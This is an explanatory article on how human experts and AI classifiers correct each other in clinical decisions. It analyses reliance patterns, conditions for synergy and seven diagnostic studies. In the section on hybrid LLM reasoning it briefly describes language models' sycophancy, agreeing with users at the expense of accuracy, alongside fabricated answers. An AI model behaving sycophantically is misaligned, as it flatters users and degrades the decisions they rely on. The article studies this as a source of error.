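# Mutual error correction between people and AI: interactionist accounts of joint decision making

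## What an interactionist account of human-machine decisions claims

Many decisions now draw on both a person's judgment and a machine's. A doctor reads a scan and also sees a classifier's output, or a loan officer weighs an application alongside a computed risk of default. An interactionist account explains the quality of such decisions by how the person and the machine exchange and combine their judgments, rather than by the ability of either one alone. Much of the current interest in such accounts comes from the disappointing finding that pairing a good AI with a good expert often gives results no better than the AI's alone.

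A radiologist looks at an MRI scan of a knee and sees nothing wrong. This opinion, formed before she sees any machine output, is the first judgment. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, labels the same scan abnormal, and that label is the AI advice. After seeing it, she keeps or changes her opinion and records the final decision. The interaction protocol is the rule that she judges first, then sees the advice, then decides. A different protocol might show her the label together with the scan, or only when she asks for it. The radiologist and the classifier together form a joint system.

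Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed an experiment in which twelve radiologists worked under this protocol on 120 knee lesions. The AI's advice was simulated, not produced by a working model. Alone, the radiologists were right 76 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. The final decisions were right 77 percent of the time, three points less than if the radiologists had always copied the AI's answer. The experiment therefore showed human augmentation, meaning that people did better with the AI than without it, but not synergy, which requires the joint decision to be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. Many papers call synergy "complementarity".

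The counts show where accuracy was lost, though they need some caution, since they add up to 1,548 readings and twelve people reading 120 cases would give 1,440. Radiologist and AI disagreed in 507 readings. The AI was right in 284 of these, and the radiologists switched to its answer in only 46. The radiologists were right in the other 223, and they kept their answer in 202. They therefore kept their own answer in 91 percent of the disagreements where they were right and in 84 percent of those where they were wrong, which looks more like a habit of standing firm than an ability to tell good advice from bad. If every disagreement had been settled in favour of whichever party was right, and the other readings left unchanged, accuracy would have been about 94 percent instead of 77. Nobody can do that perfectly, because nobody knows at the time who is right, but interactionists hope to gain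 some of that difference.

### The individualist and delegation views

Improving the members of a human-AI pair does not always improve the pair's decisions. The individualist view assumes that it does, and so recommends training the radiologists or buying a better classifier. Much AI research makes the same assumption, since developers mostly test their models alone, on fixed benchmarks. In another of the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. The endoscopists alone scored 77 percent and the tool 73 percent, but the final decisions scored 80 percent. Comparing this result with the knee study shows that the pair with the more accurate AI is not necessarily the more successful one. The comparison cannot show that a weaker AI is better to work with, because the disease, the doctors and the software all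 differed between the two studies.

The individualist is still right that individual ability limits what any exchange can achieve. In 83 of the knee readings both parties were wrong, and no way of settling disagreements helps where there is no disagreement. Campagner and colleagues conclude that synergy, meaning a gain over the better member, does not depend primarily on how accurate each party is alone. But a patient cares about the accuracy itself, and a lone classifier that is right 95 percent of the time is better than a pair that has synergy but is right 80 percent of the time.

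The delegation view instead assigns each case to either the person or the AI. Typically, the AI keeps the cases it can handle with confidence and passes the others to the person. Only one party judges each case, so there are no judgments to combine. This saves labour, and it may be the right arrangement where cases sort cleanly into easy and hard. But the person gets no help with the difficult cases the AI passes on, and nobody gives a second opinion on the cases it keeps.

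The interactionist account makes two testable predictions. First, if the person and the model stay the same and only the protocol changes, accuracy should change. Second, if the model improves but people keep settling disagreements the same way, much of the improvement should not show up in the final decision.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what evidence of synergy is useful for. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat synergy as one sign that a particular way of working is reliable, to be weighed with others, such as whether the team meets the standards of its field. For them, it matters less as a score than as something patients, managers and regulators can use to decide how much to rely on the output. This seems right for practice, because a one-point gain in a single experiment is weak evidence of how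 the team will do with future patients.

Others think one person and one AI are too small a unit to study. Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021), in *The need to move away from agential-AI*, showed more than 70 clinicians three electrocardiograms, each with two diagnoses, one supposedly from a senior cardiologist and one from a certified AI system. Both diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers assigned them to the two sources at random. The clinicians endorsed one of the two 70 percent of the time, and in 57 percent of those cases they chose the cardiologist's. Because the labels were random, the quality of the advice cannot explain this preference, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. Cabitza and colleagues take such results as a reason to build AI as a shared tool for a group of practitioners who talk to each other, rather than as a second agent facing one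 user. Natali et al. (2026) give this some support. In their experiments, AI improved the results of both individuals and groups, but discussion with peers helped more, and groups relied on the AI less than individuals did.

### Where the idea comes from

The older source is human factors research, the study of how people work with machines such as autopilots and plant controllers. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes three kinds of failure in the use of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that operators stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the operator's performance. In the AI literature, misuse has become over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, and disuse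 has become under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI when it is right.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of too much trust and one of too little. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Because more trust would have helped in the mills but would have been the wrong remedy on the ship, Lee and See argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, where people rely on a system as far as its abilities warrant. They focus on trust because operators often cannot fully understand a complex system, and trust then guides what they do.

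Erik Hollnagel and David Woods went further by treating operator and machine as a single unit, a "joint cognitive system", and asking how well it keeps control of its task. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, apply this approach to AI. They describe the person and the machine as two coupled control loops, each taking in the state of the task, comparing it with a goal and acting to reduce the difference. Neither starts with all the relevant information. In emergency care, for example, an algorithm may predict from health data how many staff a patient will need, while the nurse knows that the patient will need more because they do not speak the language. Schrills and Franke offer their model as a design aid and leave open whether it predicts how users behave.

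The other source is the psychology of reasoning, where Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber call their theory interactionist. They hold that human reason serves mainly to produce arguments and justifications for other people and to evaluate theirs. This would explain why a person reasoning alone gathers points for her own side, and why she often does better in discussion, where others supply the objections.

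These two lines of work developed separately, one from studies of cockpits and control rooms and the other from experiments on argument, and they make different claims. In classic automation research, a person supervises a machine, and correction runs mostly in one direction. Mercier and Sperber describe two people who both give reasons and judge them. Their theory does not settle whether these findings carry over to a partner whose developers have trained it to satisfy its users, and the question remains open. The label "interactionist" is also loose. Campagner and colleagues write of interaction-centric design, and others write of hybrid intelligence or teaming. They share a choice of what to study much more than a common theory.

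### The case for studying the exchange first

*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest argument for that decision. The paper is about large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

The interactionist account starts from the premise that people and models will both remain imperfect. Human biases persist, it argues, even when motivated experts face simple probability problems with high stakes, and attempts to correct them through visual aids, accountability or nudges have brought modest gains that do not generalise well. The model errors it lists are fabricated facts, answers that change with the wording of a question, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Its case for expecting such imperfection to last is weaker now, because it relies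 partly on arguments from 2020 and 2021 that systems trained on text capture its form but not its meaning, and models have since done much that those arguments seemed to rule out. But the premise requires only that some errors remain, which is a safe assumption for now.

The account also assumes that people and models err differently, so that each could in principle catch what the other misses. The hope of synergy rests on this premise, but Passerini and colleagues give it only one sentence and a few citations. The premise is not obvious, because models learn from human writing, and Passerini and colleagues also acknowledge that LLMs exhibit some human biases.

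Passerini and colleagues focus mainly on how interaction between people and AI can amplify old errors and create new ones, a premise that individualist accounts leave out. Fluent, confident fabrications encourage over-reliance, especially among users who do not know the subject, so the people best protected are those who already know the answer. Experts have the opposite problem of trusting their own judgment too much. A model could challenge them, but sycophancy makes this less likely, and an expert who is challenged too forcefully may stop listening to the model altogether. Passerini and colleagues admit that it is extremely difficult to predict which of these tendencies will prevail in a given exchange.

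Errors can arise even when neither party says anything false. Imagine a physician who suspects a rare infection and asks a chatbot which of the patient's symptoms fit. The chatbot lists them correctly. She then asks for similar cases, and it gives her real ones. She never asks what else could cause the same symptoms, and the two answers may draw on the same few sources, in which case she counts the same evidence twice. She becomes more confident than the evidence justifies. Testing the physician or the chatbot alone would not reveal this error.

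Passerini and colleagues conclude that the interaction should be a primary target of LLM research, with two goals, mutual understanding and team performance above that of either party. The premises support a somewhat weaker conclusion, that the exchange can add or remove errors. They do not establish that these errors outnumber the ones a better model would avoid. Much of the third premise is inferred from biases that psychologists found in people and faults that engineers found in models, with few measurements of the two together. Most of the article's remedies for fabrication, inconsistency and sycophancy are also changes to the model, such as retrieving documents before answering, using different training data or adjusting its internal states. An individualist would support all of these changes, but an interactionist would also test whether a less sycophantic model leads its users to better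 decisions, which a benchmark score for the model does not measure.

One objection to an interactionist account is that models may improve until the person has nothing left to add. This could happen even if models still make mistakes. If a model errs once in a thousand cases and a human reviewer overrules it ten times, once rightly and nine times wrongly, the reviewer has replaced one error with nine. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) accept in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that unless people and AI complement each other, one could rely on either alone.

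Evidence can settle this objection task by task. Researchers would have to test the person, a current model and the pair on the same cases, then count how often the final decision was right when it went against the AI. In the knee study, the radiologists' view prevailed over the AI's 440 times and was correct in 202 of them, or 46 percent, so the objection holds under that protocol. It would hold permanently if the figure stayed below half whatever protocol or training people tried, and it would fail if a different way of presenting the advice raised the figure well above half.

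People can contribute information as well as skill. A nurse who knows what language a patient speaks can add something to any model that never receives this fact, however capable the model is. Many countries also legally require human oversight of high-stakes uses of AI, as Passerini and colleagues note. Where a person must sign off, the interactionist's question still matters even if the AI is better than the person, because a reviewer who can veto its decisions but has no good sense of when to do so will make the joint decisions less accurate.

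### How much exchange the studied systems allow

People and AI can correct each other only if information can pass both ways between them, and most of the systems that researchers have tested don't allow this. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez and colleagues (2025) screened more than 3,400 papers published between 2013 and June 2023 and kept 105 that had people make complete decisions with AI support. They found 131 distinct sequences of interaction in these papers and sorted them by pattern. One sequence can show several patterns, so the pattern counts add up to more than 131.

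| Pattern | What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The person sees the case and the AI's answer together, then decides | 67 |
| AI-follow | The person judges first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise | 28 |
| Request-driven | The person has to ask for the AI's answer or for supporting information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI supplies something related, such as a risk level, but no answer | 16 |
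| User adjustment | The person alters the AI's inputs or outputs, or gives it feedback | 9 |
| Delegation | One party hands the case to the other | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for information step by step, then gives its answer | 6 |

Only user adjustment and dialogue let the person influence what the AI proposes on the case, and together they account for at most 15 sequences, about one in nine. Even in these, the person's influence was limited. In the dialogues, people mostly supplied constraints so that the system could propose a solution. In several of the adjustment studies, the person's feedback was used to improve the model later and did not affect the current decision. Someone who spotted a mistake usually had no way to point it out to the AI and get a reconsidered answer.

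The search ended in mid-2023, before most research on chatbots as advisers had appeared, so the share of dialogue is probably higher today. The older designs still matter because so much of the evidence on reliance comes from them. In 39 of the 105 articles, researchers simulated the AI, and more than half of the decision tasks went to people without special expertise. The popular AI-first design also makes correction hard to study because it doesn't record the person's first judgment. When the final decision matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the AI changed the person's mind or the person would have decided the same way without it.

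## When correction makes the pair better than either member

In experiments so far, people working with an AI have on average done better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

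Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores. The pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever party did better alone (interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small effect. The typical result was therefore human augmentation without synergy, as in the knee study.

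The results varied widely around this average, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair beat both members when people outperformed the AI, with an effect of 0.46, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on creating open-ended content, although the second figure rests on 34 comparisons and its interval includes zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

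Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy across tasks. People scored 55 percent at spotting fake hotel reviews, while the AI scored 73 and the two together scored 69. People scored 81 percent at classifying birds, while the AI again scored 73 and the two together scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. This ability would matter in nearly all the systems in the meta-analysis, because people made the final decision in more than 95 percent of them.

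Reviews that count published benefits are more favorable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams but defined effectiveness inconsistently. Some of these benefits may be human augmentation only. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that experiments in which AI helps people are more likely to be published, so their figure of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for synergy.

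Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same 74 papers to see whether the experiments gave people a fair chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they report that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback. Synergy was slightly positive in those conditions (0.12) and negative without feedback (−0.17), but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations, with synergy at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

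None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues give good reason to doubt that −0.23 is a fixed property of people working with AI, but they don't yet have an experiment that shows how far feedback can raise it. Both analyses also cover studies only up to mid-2023. Models have improved since then, so there are probably more tasks now where AI alone beats people alone, and on such tasks pairs have tended to do worse than the AI alone.

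### The eight reliance patterns

Campagner and colleagues follow individual cases to see where in the exchange a pair gains or loses accuracy, which an average effect does not show. They record each case as a three-digit reliance pattern. The digits show, in order, whether the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The table lists all eight patterns, with their counts in the knee study and the colorectal endoscopy study.

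| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The person was wrong and rejected correct advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The person was wrong and accepted correct advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The person was right and accepted wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
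| 101 | The person was right and rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |

Human correction means that 101 is more frequent than 010, so when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. The person can miss most of the AI's errors and still meet this condition. For example, someone who overrules the AI three times in a thousand cases and is right twice meets it. Algorithmic correction means that 011 is more frequent than 100, so when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

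The framework also uses an agreement rule, under which the final decision must match the person and the AI whenever those two agree. Patterns 001 and 110 then never occur. A designer can enforce the rule by asking for a second decision only when the two disagree. Without the rule, a person may abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed. In a task with two possible answers, this is the only way to produce either pattern.

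### The condition for synergy

The exact condition follows from adding up the patterns in which each party is right and subtracting. Let each pattern stand for its share of all cases:

- Accuracy of the final decision = 001 + 011 + 101 + 111
- Accuracy of the AI alone = 010 + 011 + 110 + 111
- Accuracy of the person alone = 100 + 101 + 110 + 111

Subtracting the second line from the first, and then the third from the first, gives the two differences that define synergy:

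- Final decision minus AI = (101 − 010) − (110 − 001)
- Final decision minus person = (011 − 100) − (110 − 001)

The pair has synergy when both differences are positive. This is Theorem 4, the most general theorem in the paper by Campagner and colleagues. The first bracket in each line measures how strongly one of the two corrections operates. The bracket they share, 110 − 001, is the net loss of correct answers from abandoning answers on which the person and the AI agreed. Under the agreement rule it is zero, which leaves human correction in one line and algorithmic correction in the other. Under this rule, the pair therefore has synergy exactly when both corrections operate.

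If one party is better alone, only one type of correction needs checking. Suppose the AI is better. It must then be right in more of the disagreements than the person, so 010 + 011 is greater than 100 + 101. If human correction also holds, 101 is greater than 010, so 011 must be greater than 100, which means that algorithmic correction holds too. So the only check needed is whether people are right more often than not when they overrule a better AI, or when they give way to a worse one.

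Under the agreement rule, a pair has synergy exactly when it settles a larger share of its disagreements correctly than it would by always siding with the better party. People who keep their own answer equally often whether they are right or wrong settle disagreements correctly at a rate between the two parties' own rates, so the pair cannot beat its better member. Synergy therefore requires using some information about the particular case. Campagner and colleagues cite a more general result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, who showed that rules based only on the two parties' overall accuracy cannot in general produce synergy.

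Appropriate reliance, the goal of much of the literature, may still leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues formalise it as accepting correct advice more often than rejecting it and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 125 cases, and the AI is right in 100 of them. The person accepts 60 of the 100 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones, which meets both requirements. But the person has overruled the AI rightly 20 times and wrongly 40 times, so the pair gets 20 fewer cases right than the AI would have alone.

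### The knee and colorectal studies worked through

In the knee study, the radiologists' first judgments were right in 1,181 of 1,548 readings (21 + 202 + 11 + 947), or 76 percent. The AI was right in 1,242, or 80 percent, and the final decisions in 1,196, or 77 percent. When the radiologists overruled the AI, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so overruling it reduced the number of correct readings by 36. They also abandoned a correct answer they shared with the AI 11 times and a wrong one once, a net loss of 10 more. These two losses explain why the final decisions had 46 fewer correct readings than the AI.

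Algorithmic correction held, because the radiologists switched to the AI's answer rightly 46 times and wrongly 21 times, a net gain of 25. Subtracting the same 10 leaves 15, the number of readings by which they improved on their first judgments. They settled 49 percent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, and would have got 56 percent right if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

In the colorectal study, the endoscopists' own answers were right in 8,131 of 10,580 readings (77 percent) and the tool's in 7,715 (73 percent). The final decisions were right in 8,490 (80 percent). The endoscopists overruled the tool rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, a net gain of 703 correct decisions. They switched to its answer rightly 827 times and wrongly 540 times, a net gain of 287. They settled 69 percent of disagreements correctly, compared with the 58 percent they would have settled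 correctly by always keeping their own answer.

The pairs also gained a net 72 correct readings from cases where endoscopist and tool had agreed, because the endoscopists abandoned a wrong shared answer 245 times and a correct one 173 times. That is a fifth of the pairs' total gain of 359 over the endoscopists' first judgments. It is hard to say that one party corrected the other here, because the tool had given the same answer that the endoscopist abandoned. A second look at the video may have been enough. Every study in which people judge twice has this problem, and a control group that judged twice without advice would show how much of the gain comes from the AI.

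### Synergy in three of seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the same analysis to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made an initial judgment, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overruled the AI: rightly / wrongly | Switched to the AI: rightly / wrongly | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
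| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | No |
| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | No |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | No |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | Yes |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | Yes |
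| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | Yes |

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, and in each of those the clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same division across their much larger set. Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction held only in the three with synergy.

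Some of these results may be due to chance. In the capsule study, clinicians overruled the AI rightly 336 times and wrongly 350 times, which is nearly even. In the knee study, the split was 202 to 238, and 440 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven about one time in ten. Readings by the same doctor are also not independent, which makes chance differences larger. Of the four failures of human correction, only the one in the bleeding study is too large to attribute easily to chance.

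Several of the table's totals raise a further doubt because they do not match the designs that Campagner and colleagues describe. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would give 84 readings, but the counts add up to 288. Twenty-one people reading 20 ECGs would give 420, but the counts add up to exactly twice that. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, who ran the ECG and knee experiments, had the ECG readers decide once after the AI's advice and again after an explanation of it (*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, 2023). Counting both decisions would explain the doubling.

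The mismatch in the knee study has no such simple explanation. The 2023 paper confirms that there were 12 radiologists. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) reports 14 for what appears to be the same experiment, but that would give 1,680 readings, which does not fit either. The colorectal total is only four short of the 10,584 readings its design implies, so that row is the safest to rely on.

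The original knee paper reached the opposite conclusion about synergy. When radiologists judged first and then saw the AI's answer without an explanation, Cabitza and colleagues measured 84 to 85 percent accuracy, above the AI's 80. With an added heat map showing which parts of the scan had influenced the AI, accuracy fell to 73 percent for the less experienced radiologists and 80 percent for the others. Half the cases came with the heat map and half without, so pooling them would hide the better result, but the average would still be about 81 percent, not the 77 in the later paper. The knee row shows how the method works, but whether those radiologists had synergy remains unsettled.

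### The "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to what they call a dominance trap, in which a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting its mistakes. If they are right, the doctors in those four studies should seldom have overruled the AI and should often have given up correct answers for its wrong ones.

Their counts show the reverse. The doctors kept their own answer in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements in the four studies without synergy, and in 47 to 73 percent in the three with synergy. In all four studies without synergy, doctors rejected correct advice (010) far more often than they accepted wrong advice (100): 238 times to 21 in the knee study, 102 to 12 for ECGs, 649 to 75 for bleeding risk and 350 to 61 for capsule endoscopy. When a doctor was wrong and the AI right, the doctor accepted the correction 16 percent of the time in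 the knee study and 34 to 41 percent in the others.

Another test is to ask which kind of mistake the pair would have had to avoid to beat the AI. If the radiologists in the knee study had never been misled, they would have gained 21 readings and still been 25 behind the AI. Rejecting all wrong advice would have produced synergy only in the capsule study, whereas accepting more good advice would have produced it in the knee, ECG and bleeding studies as well. In the knee study, the radiologists would have had to accept 93 of the 284 correct answers they needed, instead of 46. This points to under-reliance, which the 2023 paper also reports for its radiologists, with or without the heat maps.

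Campagner and colleagues also describe the trap more loosely, as a failure to identify the cases in which a generally better AI is wrong. This description fits the data slightly better, since the doctors did overrule the AI in the wrong cases. But when the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 to 91 percent of the time. They mostly had trouble recognising when they were wrong themselves. Over-reliance may well be the main problem elsewhere, but these studies were poorly suited to detecting it, because a doctor who has just committed to a diagnosis has a reason to defend it.

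A strong AI does make synergy harder, but simple arithmetic can explain why without any change in how people behave. *Five Degrees of Separation* estimates the accuracy of a protocol in which the person judges first as

HA + [H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A] × R

where H is the person's accuracy, A is the AI's, and R is the share of disagreements that the pair settles correctly. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the square bracket covers disagreements. The formula assumes that the two err independently, so error overlap would change the numbers.

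For a person who is right 76 percent of the time, it implies that the pair must settle at least 56 percent of disagreements correctly to beat an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. The threshold rises to 74 percent for an AI with 90 percent accuracy and 97 percent for one with 99 percent accuracy. As the AI improves, the person is wrong in a larger share of the disagreements, so overruling the AI is less likely to be right.

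The same reasoning could explain much of the pattern in the meta-analysis. In the bleeding and capsule studies, doctors kept their own answer about 85 percent of the time when they were right and about 65 percent of the time when they were wrong. If a person who behaves this way has 100 disagreements with a weaker AI and is right in 60 of them, the pair settles 65 correctly. That is five more than the person would alone, so the pair shows synergy. If the same person has 100 disagreements with a stronger AI that is right in 60 of them, the pair settles 55 correctly, five fewer than the AI would alone, so there is no synergy even though the person is just as discerning.

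The seven studies give only mixed support to the suggestion that better performers are better judges of when to trust themselves. The clinicians rating colitis were the most accurate, at 83 percent, but they kept 78 percent of their right answers and 66 percent of their wrong ones, a gap of about 11 points. The ECG readers were the least accurate, at 59 percent, and their gap was 27 points. Yet the colitis raters achieved synergy and the ECG readers did not, because the colitis raters' AI was weaker relative to their own ability. Synergy therefore depends heavily on the difference in accuracy between the person and the AI, and Campagner and colleagues are too quick to conclude that it depends mainly on how the two interact and much less on how accurate each is alone.

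The protocol can still matter a great deal. In the ECG experiment, Cabitza and colleagues randomly assigned a second group of readers to see the AI's answer together with the trace. With the same AI, which was 70 percent accurate, this group scored 82 to 83 percent. Synergy was evidently possible on those cases despite the AI's large advantage.

### What the theorem leaves open

An obvious objection to the theorem is that it follows from the definitions by subtraction, so no experiment could have contradicted it. Campagner and colleagues describe the colitis study as empirical validation of their result, but any study with synergy would have satisfied the condition. Human correction failed in the four studies where the AI was better and synergy was absent, but this is not a discovery either. When doctors rarely depart from answers they share with the AI, failed correction and absent synergy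 are nearly the same fact. The theorem also gives hospitals no method for getting staff to overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly.

The objection is correct, but the accounts are still useful because different mistakes can produce the same shortfall. In the knee study, they show that training radiologists to resist bad advice could not have made up the shortfall by itself. A hospital that looked only at final accuracy, and had read about the dangers of over-reliance, might have paid for that training. A third bracket in the accounts, for abandoned shared answers, also shows when a gain has little to do with correction. In the colitis study, this bracket supplies 37 of the 70 readings by which the clinicians improved on their first judgments.

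The counts can also help separate two kinds of failure that Steyvers and Kumar (2023) distinguish in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. A pair may have no potential for synergy because one party is much better and the other has little to add, or the potential may exist but the person may fail to use it. The radiologists in the knee study had something to add, but the 223 disagreements in which they were right overstate what anyone could have used without hindsight.

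Steyvers and Kumar propose a fairer test that statistically combines the person's and the AI's independent judgments and compares the result with the person's final decisions. If the combination is more accurate than either party alone but the person's final decisions are not, the person is failing to use available information. If the combination is no more accurate than the better party, training people to settle disagreements is less likely to help.

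The counts don't show why some people settle disagreements well. Campagner and colleagues propose that the reason is metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. A doctor with this ability would hold firm when sure and give way when unsure, and so would be better both at correcting the AI's errors and at letting the AI correct their own. The idea is plausible, but the reliance patterns can't test it because they include no confidence ratings.

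Ferrario, Facchini and Durán raise another objection in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, pointing out that synergy is known only afterwards. Filling in the three digits of a reliance pattern requires the correct answer, and a doctor who had it would not need advice. A radiologist therefore cannot use the theorem to decide whether to overrule the AI on the scan in front of her. For the same reason, a record of synergy can go out of date unnoticed if the developer updates the model or the hospital begins to see different patients.

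This is why they treat past synergy as only one sign of a reliable process, neither necessary nor sufficient. A person who always defers to a perfect AI is part of a very reliable process, even though the pair can't do better than the AI alone. Two poor judges can have synergy and still be wrong most of the time. Synergy across all patients can also hide losses for one group. The theorem, too, is best used to review a team's record. A clinic that records the first judgment, the advice, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis can check every few months whether its doctors are still right more often than wrong when they overrule the AI, and for which patients.

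Ferrario and colleagues also weigh the gain against the resources the interaction uses, such as time, training or monitoring. The gross gain is the error of the better party alone minus the error of the pair. From this they subtract the resources used, multiplied by a factor λ (lambda) that converts them into units of accuracy. The institution sets λ as the smallest gain it will accept for each unit of resources. Synergy is efficient when the gross gain divided by the resources used is greater than λ.

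In the colorectal study, the gross gain was 3.4 fewer errors per 100 readings. If consulting the tool and deciding again took an extra 30 seconds per reading (an invented figure), the endoscopists would spend about 15 minutes for each error they avoided. Many clinics would accept spending that long to avoid an error about a possible cancer. In the knee study, the gross gain was negative, so the hospital would have made fewer errors by using the AI alone, however little time consulting it took. If the law requires a radiologist to decide, however, the pair should be compared with the radiologist alone, and by that comparison the AI's advice prevented about one error per 100 readings.

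All of these sums count every error as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in fields such as radiology a rare error may be extremely harmful, so people may be worth including if they prevent such errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. We would judge the 202 right and 238 wrong decisions to overrule the AI in the knee study differently if the right ones had caught serious injuries and the wrong ones had led only to an unnecessary follow-up scan. Researchers could account for this by weighting each case in the reliance patterns by the harm an error would do, but the published counts do not separate missed injuries from false alarms.

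## Shared and separate errors

When a decision has two possible answers, a person and an AI can correct each other only where they disagree. If a radiologist and a classifier both call an injured knee normal, the classifier's label gives her no reason to look again and may make her more confident. Error overlap, the degree to which the two are wrong on the same cases, therefore limits how much they can correct each other. People can still correct some shared errors on their own, as the endoscopists in the colorectal study did in 245 of 1,371 readings.

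Suppose a person is right in 80 of every 100 cases and an AI in 85. If their errors are independent, the AI is also wrong in 15 percent of the 20 cases the person gets wrong, so both are wrong in 3 cases. The table compares this pair with a pair that shares 12 errors and a pair with a much better AI.

| Per 100 cases | AI 85% right, independent errors | AI 85% right, 12 shared errors | AI 97% right, independent errors |
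|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 77 | 77.6 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 8 | 19.4 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Disagreements | 29 | 11 | 21.8 |
| Ceiling on accuracy | 97% | 88% | 99.4% |
| Disagreements to settle correctly to beat the AI | over 59% | over 73% | over 89% |

The ceiling is the accuracy the pair would reach by settling every disagreement correctly. To beat the AI, the pair must settle more disagreements correctly than the AI would alone, or more than 17 of the 29 in the first column. With 12 shared errors, the person can catch only 3 of the AI's mistakes, and the pair must settle more than 8 of its 11 disagreements correctly. More generally, let H and A be the accuracies of the person and the AI, and B the share of cases where both are wrong. They disagree on 2 − H − A − 2B of all cases. If the AI is the more accurate of the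 two, the pair must settle more than (1 − H − B) / (2 − H − A − 2B) of those disagreements correctly to beat it. If all 15 of the AI's errors fell among the person's 20, the person would never be right when the AI was wrong, and synergy would be impossible.

Overlap also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. With independent errors, the pair agrees on 71 cases and is wrong in 3 of them, about 4 percent. With 12 shared errors, it agrees on 89 and is wrong in 12, or 13 percent. Someone who treats the AI's agreement as confirmation will therefore be overconfident in the shared answers, which neither of them will challenge.

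The last column shows the effect of a wider gap in ability. The pair still disagrees on 22 percent of cases, but the AI is now wrong in only 11 percent of those disagreements instead of 41 percent. The person can still add something, since she is right in 2.4 of the AI's 3 errors, but only if she overrules it rarely and chooses those occasions very well. This would be even harder if she shared 2 of the AI's 3 errors, because the pair would then have to settle almost 95 percent of its disagreements correctly.

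### Different accuracy, different information, different errors

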